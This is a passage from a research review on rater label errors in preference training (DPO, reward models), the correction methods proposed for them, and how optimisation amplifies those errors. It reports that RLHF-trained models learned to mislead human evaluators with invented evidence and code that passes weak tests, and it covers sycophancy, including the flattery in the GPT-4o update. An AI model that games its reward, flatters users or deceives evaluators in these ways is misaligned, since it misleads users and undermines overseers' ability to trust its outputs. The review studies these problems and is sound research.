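| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | DPO if it learned every flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 68.2% |
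| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 53.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO is almost 19 percentage points more accurate than DPO, but the way Xu and colleagues chose the flips favours their method. They scored every pair with a logistic model that used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO's own flip model. They then flipped the labels of the pairs that scored above 0.8, after adjusting the logistic model so that these pairs made up the intended share of the dataset. A pair's features therefore determined whether its label was wrong. In these tests, they gave FA-DPO's flip model only the length features, to imitate the mismatch a developer would face. This made the test somewhat harder, but length still helped to determine the flips, and the estimated flip rates closely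 matched the actual ones.

The last column shows the accuracy DPO would have if it learned the flips perfectly, keeping its original accuracy where the labels were intact and reversing its answers where they were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, this gives 0.6 × 68.2 + 0.4 × 31.8 = 53.6%. DPO's measured accuracy is within 3 percentage points of this figure at every level, so DPO probably learned the flips as if they were preferences. The experiment confirms that concentrated errors are far more harmful than uniform ones, and shows that a flip model can undo them when it has the relevant features.

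FA-DPO's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 70.8% as the share of flipped labels increased from 10% to 40%. The added errors probably made the rule behind the flips easier to detect, although more errors should make learning harder. That rule reversed every label on one side of a cutoff, which real raters are unlikely to do.

The advantage was smaller when a language model judged the generated answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, answers from the FA-DPO model beat those of the model before preference training 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DPO and 67.3% for ROPO. The gains were larger with bigger models. For Llama-3.1-8B at the same noise level, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 78.9% and a win rate of 68.5%, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% for DPO.

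FA-DPO's accuracy depends heavily on the warm-up. On HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, DPO was 83.5% accurate with 20% of labels flipped. FA-DPO reached 96.8% to 98.6% with the warm-up, depending on how often it alternated, but only 77.0% to 85.0% without it. Since several explanations fit the labels, the starting point seems to determine which one the method finds.

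FA-DPO also can't represent a bias towards longer responses, because its features don't record which response is longer. If this bias leads raters to choose the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, FA-DPO can fit their labels by giving the longer one a higher reward. An estimated flip rate of zero leaves that difference in reward unchanged, and any higher rate up to 35% increases it.

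### SelectiveRM: dropping inconsistent labels

Other methods try to remove suspect labels instead of estimating how often they are wrong. Pan and colleagues, whose audit of preference datasets appears in an earlier section, propose one called SelectiveRM. It uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points. The method repeats four steps:

1. It represents each prompt and response as a fixed list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
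2. It gives a cost to every possible match between a recorded label and a model prediction. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
3. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a chosen share of the data, such as 80%.
4. It trains the reward model on the matched labels and ignores the rest.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses is hard to match and tends to be excluded. Pan and colleagues found that the best share of labels to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs to estimate how many labels are wrong.

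Pan and colleagues prove that the average clean loss on the items the method keeps is at most the cost of the matching plus the average flip rate among those items times the largest possible loss. The proof assumes that similar texts receive similar rewards and that the loss obeys the triangle inequality. The paper suggests using squared error or cross-entropy, but neither obeys that inequality. The bound does not cover the discarded items. The method's success depends on the kept items containing far fewer errors, which Pan and colleagues argue but do not prove.

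SelectiveRM was more accurate than plain training on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF when some of the training labels had been flipped. Accuracy was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average label. R² rose from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method was within about 0.03 of SelectiveRM on all three. When the reward models were used to train Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

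Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if the errors resemble the systematic patterns of clean labels. A bias shared by many raters produces such errors. As with the Cleanlab audit, the labels that conflict with the model's predictions would then come from the raters who resisted the bias, and SelectiveRM would discard them.

### CleanRM: calibrating flip rates with reference labels

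Some of the same researchers address this problem with outside information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, assume that the developer has reference labels for a small part of the data, 5% in their main experiments. Their method has two stages:

1. A small network estimates two flip rates for each item, and the method uses them to convert the recorded labels into estimates of the clean ones. It trains the network with optimal transport so that these estimates match the reference labels on similar items.
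2. The method trains the reward model with backward correction, using the estimated rates.

Because CleanRM estimates two rates per item, it can represent directional error. It could learn, for example, that raters often mark long bad answers as good but rarely mark long good answers as bad. The other corrections in this section can't do this.

In the second stage, the average corrected loss is guaranteed to equal the clean loss if the flip rates are correct and add up to less than 1 for every item. According to the theorem for the first stage, the estimated rates converge to the true ones, but the proof assumes that the matching correctly links recorded labels to each possible clean label. Without that assumption, the labels can't determine the rates. Near each item, the reference labels give only the clean probability p and the noisy labels give only the recorded probability q, which leaves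 one equation for two unknown rates. For example, if p is 50% and q is 65%, the flip rates could be zero and 30%, or 20% and 50%.

The reward model can be trained without the true rates, as long as the reference labels give an accurate estimate of p in every region where raters are biased. Both pairs of rates in the example correct a recorded probability of 65% to 50%, since 0.35/0.7 and 0.15/0.3 both equal one half. If no reference label covers a particular misconception, the method has to extrapolate from other items.

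The table shows the R² of several methods in the CleanRM experiments. The two rows after SelectiveRM are versions of CleanRM with one component replaced.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Forward correction with one matrix | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
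| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Replacing the item-specific rates with a single rate removed about three quarters of the gain over plain training on PKU-SafeRLHF, 60% on UltraFeedback and slightly less than half on HelpSteer. This is good evidence that item-specific rates help when the noise varies between items. Backward correction outperformed forward correction, but Patrini and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that these reward models are small networks on top of an existing model, which limits the overfitting that makes backward correction unstable.

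CleanRM's advantage over other methods is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. It had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. On HelpSteer, CleanRM's absolute error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the method of Aydın and colleagues, which uses a single rate per item. SelectiveRM, which uses no reference labels, was close behind CleanRM on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

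A small number of reference labels was enough in these tests. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the reference set, or 3% of the training data. Better reward models also produced safer language models. For Qwen3-8B, the HarmBench safety score rose from 0.665 with plain training to 0.794 with CleanRM.

These results come from artificial noise that suits the method. Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to set each item's flip rate. The rates therefore depended on patterns that a similar model could learn, and any errors in the original labels counted as correct. The experiments also cover only labels on single responses, such as "good" or "bad". Backward correction works equally well for pairs in principle, but they left that extension to future work. For pairs, the network that estimates flip rates would need features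 showing which response is longer or more agreeable.

### When the noise does not suit the method

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, a denoising method designed for uniform noise, on other kinds of label error. The study trained reward models on comparisons between short stretches of simulated robot movement, with a program acting as the rater, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels according to different rules. RIME treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the reward model, and reverses some of the suspect labels.

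The table gives the average final return over five runs with 30% of labels flipped. Return is the simulator's true score for the robot's behaviour, so higher is better.

| Which labels were flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones (uniform noise) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with a large difference in joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
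| Pairs the reward model finds closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with similar movements that the reward model finds close | 369 | 295 | 156 |

For HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every kind of feature-dependent noise hurt performance more than uniform noise did. With 40% of labels flipped, HalfCheetah's return was 309 under uniform noise but only 2 when the flipped pairs were those the reward model scored closest together. For Walker, all four kinds hurt performance about as much as uniform noise or less. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

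RIME has particular difficulty detecting flips on the pairs the reward model scores closest, because a preference for either answer wouldn't strongly contradict the model's scores. This gives some support to Wu's finding that reversing close pairs does more harm than reversing clear ones in two of the three tasks.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no denoising step. They report that RIME was not the best in 94% of the comparisons for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped, and take this as evidence that denoising can fail to help. However, if all four methods were equally good, RIME would not be the best in 75% of comparisons, so the figures suggest that it is a poor choice for HalfCheetah and slightly better than average for the other two.

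The same error rate can do little harm or a great deal, depending on which pairs are mislabelled. Li and colleagues asked a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compare images from CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The model chose wrongly in 45.8% of comparisons, yet training on its labels gave a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers flipped the same share of labels at random. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

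None of these rules made the simulated rater favour a particular kind of movement, so the study does not test directional error. It does show that success against uniform noise is weak evidence of success against other kinds.

### Results on the original labels

Wang and colleagues provide a more relevant test. They trained on the original human labels from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, as well as on labels with random flips added. Any benefit on the original labels can't come from removing artificial noise. GPT-5 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. For the reward models, it compared the answer the reward model chose from 20 with an ordinary answer. The table gives the win rates.

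| Method | HH-RLHF, Llama | TL;DR, Llama | HH-RLHF, Qwen | TL;DR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 85.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 86.5% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8% | 86.3% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Plain reward model | 80.0% | 79.4% | 63.4% | 81.3% |
| Unbiased reward model | 81.4% | 82.8% | 67.6% | 81.5% |

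The corrected version of DPO improved on plain DPO in all four comparisons, by 5 to 14 percentage points. rDPO also improved on plain DPO every time, while cDPO, which uses label smoothing, never did. These results give developers using DPO some reason to prefer a loss that corrects for label noise over label smoothing.

It is less clear that the gains come from correcting rater errors. If they did, the corrected reward model should gain about as much, because it learns from the same labels, but it gained only 0.2 to 4.2 points. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap on every pair and does not use a flip rate, did about as well as the corrected loss on TL;DR, where DPO's gains were largest. Plain DPO may have overfitted its training pairs, which both IPO and the corrected loss can reduce even if every label is right.

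FA-DPO's results without added flips are similarly inconclusive. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO. GPT-4 produced the labels in that dataset, so the test provides little evidence about human error, and a model can score higher on accuracy by reproducing GPT-4's biases.

GPT-5 may also share the raters' bias toward agreeable answers, in which case a model that learned this bias would win more often. The win rates therefore show that corrected losses can produce answers that a strong model rates higher, which gives developers a practical reason to try these losses. To find out whether the losses remove rater errors, researchers would have to score the trained models on pairs where an independent check had found the recorded label wrong.

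## What happens when a model is optimised against the learned errors?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses from an earlier language model. Training then pushes a new language model to write more of whatever scores highest. If the reward model overrates one kind of response, that kind can become common in the trained model's answers, even if the error rarely mattered in the test.

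### Picking the best of 16 responses

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. Across the responses a language model might write to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 75% of pairs of these responses correctly.

A developer now generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 16 values from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen response's score is therefore about 2.5 above average (1.77 × 1.41). Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that increase, and the chosen response is 1.25 better than average and overrated by 1.25. Choosing with an error-free reward model would have raised quality by 1.77.

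Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Under the drift penalty, the best language model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In this example, average quality and average error each rise by 1/β, so error again makes up half of the gain in score.

Collecting more labels reduces the error from random flips, but not the error from a bias that most raters share. If the error came entirely from random flips, four times as many labels would halve its standard deviation, and the best of 16 would be 1.58 better than average. With unlimited labels, the gain would reach 1.77. If the error is a shared bias, the gain stays at 1.25.

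### When errors have heavier tails than quality

Stronger selection still improves quality in the example, but it can fail to if large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality. A reward model might be perfect except that it adds 5 to the score of any response with an invented statistic, which 1% of responses contain. It would rank 99% of pairs correctly, because few pairs include such a response, and in half of those the response with the statistic is truly better. The response it scores highest out of 16 is on average 1.5 better than the average response. Out of 100, the gain is only 1.1, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reward model, because 63% of the time at least one of the 100 contains an invented statistic, and such a response almost always gets the highest score.

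This error cannot exceed 5, so in a much larger search all the leading candidates contain the statistic and quality starts to recover. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with no upper limit. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields responses no better than average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the drift penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit.

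Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the results mostly suggested light tails. An automated search for text with extreme scores also found little to exploit. However, the researchers accept that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone do not guarantee a good result.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how optimisation changes any behaviour. Let g be 1 if a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. With r as the learned reward, the ideal result of training changes the average of g by

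Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. Agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when the covariance is positive. If the drift penalty is strong, this simplifies to whether agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones.

In the rough Chatbot Arena figures from an earlier section, the agreeing response received 65% of the labels when both responses were equally likely to be better. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this share gives agreement a reward bonus of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If the starting model agrees in half of its responses and β is 0.2, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of exp(0.62/0.2), or about 22, so the trained model agrees 96% of the time. A starting model that agreed in 0.1% of its responses would agree only about 2% of the time after the same training. Shapira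 and colleagues make the general point that amplification needs a starting model that sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

They also trace the reward back to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing them over correcting ones are positive on average. The response type with the higher average reward can therefore differ from the one raters choose most often. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are still slightly negative, because the strong preference against agreeing in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for it in the other nine.

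Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The net effect of training therefore depends on the mix of questions. The experiment doesn't show that raters caused the preference for agreement, since reward models can have biases that don't come from raters.

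### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether a trained model also fools people or only the reward model. If it fooled only the reward model, people would notice.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to judge which answer was right and could consult the passage. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

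For the questions, the team trained one model against a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements of 250 questions per task changed.

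| Measure | Questions, task reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests. One faulty program passed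 all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The design has limits even if everything ran as intended. The models had only 7 billion parameters. The evaluators judged single outputs, so their error rates are not flip rates for preference pairs. The study also counted unsure evaluators as rejecting the output, which adds errors whenever the output was right.

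### Did the training set-up cause the result?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the training code. It cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. Both reward models also scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not recognise the right answers and the language model could not learn them. In a rerun of the original code, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

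The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't support that. When they reintroduced the missing-text faults and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore also have contributed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

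*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply from Wen's team. The team argues that withholding the passage was realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long source. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention that the passage was withheld.

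The experiment is best read as a test of an extreme case. If the reward carries almost no information about correctness but some about persuasiveness, the model learns to persuade, and it also persuades people who took no part in the training. The same may happen with questions that raters cannot check. The size of the effect does not generalise to ordinary training, where raters can at least sometimes tell right from wrong.

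*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports higher approval alongside less honest answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. The model also made more unverified claims and more literally true but misleading statements in a simulated marketplace.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

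OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

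OpenAI had therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to clear it for release. If users overrate agreeable answers, both steps contain the same error, so the trial cannot reveal it. The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of each change's effect. Thumbs-up ratings from users judging answers to their own questions may also be more biased than the choices of paid raters.

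### Is preference training the main source of sycophancy?

Recent measurements suggest that much sycophancy is present before preference training starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image. After the models had learned from example responses, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

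The 92% figure makes the contribution of preference training look smaller than it sometimes was, because it compares total scores rather than increases. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 72.1% of the time before any of these later stages, 84.8% after training on example responses and 92.0% after preference training. Preference training accounted for more than a third of that increase. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. But the largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from a stage that rewards checkable answers.

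Yang and colleagues also point out that stronger models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote many of the example responses. Rater bias could have entered the open models through those responses, and the study can't measure how much did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that the mixed findings on RLHF partly reflect a poor measure, which is how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer, and later training mostly changes the firmness.

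These results are evidence against the claim that preference labels are the main cause of sycophancy in every model. They are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts that sycophancy increases only where the reward favours agreement.

### Penalties, fresh labels and ensembles

Developers have several ways to limit overoptimisation, the point at which further training raises the score but not quality. The most common is the drift penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost by training on a flawed reward. Each response's error enters the formula as exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so halving β squares that factor. A strong penalty therefore keeps errors from dominating but also limits improvements in quality. In the bell-curve example, half of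 the gain in score is error, however strong the penalty is.

The penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. It measures drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which stays small if the model changes only a small share of its responses. Suppose the starting model writes a response once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by 1,000. If the model learns to write it 1% of the time, the average score rises by 10 at a divergence of about 0.08. By comparison, picking the best of 16 responses has a divergence of about 1.8. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors the score can rise without limit with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. For the reward models they tested, however, using the most extreme text they found to raise the average score by about 0.02 would have required a divergence of about 13.

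A second remedy is to collect new labels on the trained model's own responses and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation shrank, particularly when they pooled the labels from all rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as correct, so the new labels contained no errors. The experiment therefore shows that new labels correct a reward model that has generalised badly to unfamiliar responses, but not that they correct a bias in the raters, who would repeat it in each round.

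The third remedy is to average several reward models. If half of the error variance in the best-of-16 example is shared and the rest is independent, averaging many models raises the gain in quality from 1.25 to 1.44, still short of 1.77. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. In experiments, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not end it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdict of several evaluator models first improved at mathematics problems, then got worse while its reward kept rising.

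Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. The method requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and they did not test it in training.

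### Flip rates after training

Optimisation also affects the noise models in the previous sections, because it changes which responses raters see. In the best-of-16 example, if raters judge by quality plus the same error, they choose the worse of two ordinary responses 25% of the time. When each response is the best of 16, this rises to about 34%, even though the raters are just as careful. The selected responses differ less in the qualities that raters can see, so errors decide more of the comparisons.

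Training can also make the hardest pairs more common. In the mixed dataset from earlier sections, raters err on 60% of the pairs in one group and 10% in the other. If training raises the first group's share of the dataset from 30% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 25% to 40%. A correction that assumes a single flip rate of 25% would then be badly wrong. A correction with a separate rate for each group would still work, provided those rates had not changed.

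The study by Wen and colleagues suggests that those rates can change too. The questions and time limits were the same before and after training, but the evaluators made more mistakes because the model had learned to write wrong answers that were harder to catch. The original pairs contain few such answers, so a flip model fitted to them may account for a feature such as length and still underestimate how often raters now err. If both responses in a new pair contain the same well-hidden mistake, the label carries no information about that mistake, so even a correct flip rate would not help.

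## What outside information can reveal rater errors?

A developer cannot tell from labels alone whether raters share a bias or a taste, so measuring error requires other evidence. Some of it comes from people who know more than the raters, and the rest comes from changing the answers, the analysis or the raters' working conditions.

### Checking a sample of labels

The most direct method is an audit, in which experts judge a sample of pairs without seeing the recorded labels, or the developer compares the responses with verified answers. Suppose the raters were wrong on 30% of 400 checked pairs. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points, so the true flip rate is probably between about 25.5% and 34.5%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many checks.

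If errors cluster on rare pairs, a random sample of the whole dataset wastes most of the checks on other pairs. For example, if specialist questions with a long, wrong answer make up 2% of the data, a random sample of 400 pairs contains about eight such pairs. A stratified audit avoids this by dividing the data into groups, for example by subject, difficulty and length gap, and sampling each group separately.

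Results can vary greatly by subject. In the clinical study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians marked 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms as harmful or inaccurate, compared with 38.2% in pathology and 0.5% in endocrinology. These are failure rates for the models, not flip rates for the raters, but they show that an average can obscure large differences between subjects. Rates from small groups can also mislead. The study lists general surgery among the safest specialties because none of 41 answers failed, but a true failure rate of 7% would still produce no failures in 41 answers about one time in twenty.

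Measuring directional error requires estimating two flip rates per group, which takes more expert checks. Suppose experts prefer the longer response in 200 of 400 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. If raters chose wrongly on 40 of the pairs where the longer response was better and 62 of the pairs where the shorter one was, the flip rates are 20% and 31%. The 11-point gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 19.5 points.

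Relatively few checks can show whether most labels in a group are wrong, which determines whether plain training learns the wrong answer. If 60% of the group's labels are wrong, the expected error rate in a sample of 100 is two standard errors above 50%.

Expert time is the main cost. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made 3,069 judgements of legal documents, and the researchers valued their time at about $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. At that price, 400 checks would cost about $6,300, and an audit of 24 groups with 400 checks each would cost about $150,000. The lawyers gave professional opinions and did not have to verify every citation, so a thorough check would probably cost more.

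### When the experts are wrong too

Expert mistakes bias an audit's estimate of the raters' error rate, and checking more pairs does not remove the bias. Its direction depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes as the experts. Suppose raters are wrong on 30% of pairs and experts on 10%. If their errors are independent, raters and experts disagree on 34% of pairs (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), so the audit overstates the raters' error rate. If the experts' errors all fall on pairs that the raters also get wrong, the two groups disagree on only 20% of pairs, so the audit understates it.

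Elhassan and colleagues checked clinicians' preferences against the same clinicians' safety ratings. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on accuracy or harmlessness, they reversed the preference before ranking the models. According to the study's figures, such conflicts affect at most about 6% of comparisons. The method detects preferences that contradict a clinician's own safety ratings, but not mistakes the clinician failed to notice.

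A second label is more useful if it comes from someone with different information. Pan and colleagues, whose CleanRM method trains on reference labels, suggest collecting these labels through expert audits or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation by similar raters removes careless mistakes but reproduces any misconception the raters share.

On some tasks, even the best available expert cannot reliably pick the better answer. Where a proof checker or thorough software tests exist, they can replace the expert. Law has no such check. *JudgmentBench* points out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, so case outcomes are a poor guide to writing quality. It instead had a language model write each document at three intended levels of quality, which gave an order that did not depend on the raters. The reliability of that order depends on the prompts. Where nobody can verify an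 answer or construct one of known quality, an audit measures agreement with experts, and the developer has to decide how much to rely on that agreement.

### Editing one feature at a time

An audit counts errors but doesn't show what caused them. To test whether raters prefer length itself, a developer can write longer versions of answers with the same content, then ask raters to choose between the two versions in random order. The longer version can't win by being more informative. If raters choose it in 60% of 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

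The result also gives a rough prediction of the flip rates. Suppose one of two equally long answers is certainly better, and the same raters choose it 73% of the time. If their attraction to length adds to the difference in quality in the Bradley–Terry formula, they will err 20% of the time when the better answer is longer and 36% when it is shorter. But the attraction may be stronger when raters cannot judge the content, and then these figures would be too optimistic for hard questions.

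The attraction counts as an error only if the two versions are equally good, and edits often change more than the developer intended. In an example from model training, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared training on short, rewritten answers (median 143 characters) with training on the originals (median 1,076). To separate length from style, it added a third condition with the originals cut to almost exactly the lengths of the rewritten answers. The cuts also removed clarifying questions, hedges and lists, so this condition could not isolate the effect of length.

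The same accident would spoil an experiment with raters. An answer that loses its hedges in editing sounds more confident, and raters who prefer it may be responding to the tone. Having a language model make the edits does not solve the problem, since *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that asking for one style changes others as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to hold the other features steady, for example by keeping lengths roughly equal when they added jargon. A developer can also measure hedging, formatting and the number of claims after each edit, and have a separate group of people check that the facts are unchanged.

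Edits can also create pairs with a known winner. The developer inserts a false claim into a copy of a correct answer, then makes the correct answer longer in some pairs and the false one longer in others. Choosing the false answer is an error by a factual standard, so the share of raters' choices that are false in each arrangement is its flip rate, and no expert has to judge every pair. With 400 pairs in each arrangement and flip rates of 20% and 31%, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points.

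In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers. The raters, who included experts as well as crowdworkers, rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reader notices a short answer or a grammatical mistake immediately but has to know or check the facts to notice a false claim.

Planted errors may not resemble the errors models make on their own. A wrong date inserted into a finished answer can contradict the sentences around it, which makes it easy to spot. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF their model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, so a test with crude planted errors could make raters look more reliable than they are.

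### Controlling for length and style

Regression requires no new answers or expert checks. It uses existing comparisons to estimate how much a difference in length shifts the choice, then removes that shift. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They gave the log-odds of preferring the model's answer three parts:

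- the difference in strength between the two models
- a coefficient times tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
- an adjustment for how hard the instruction is for the baseline

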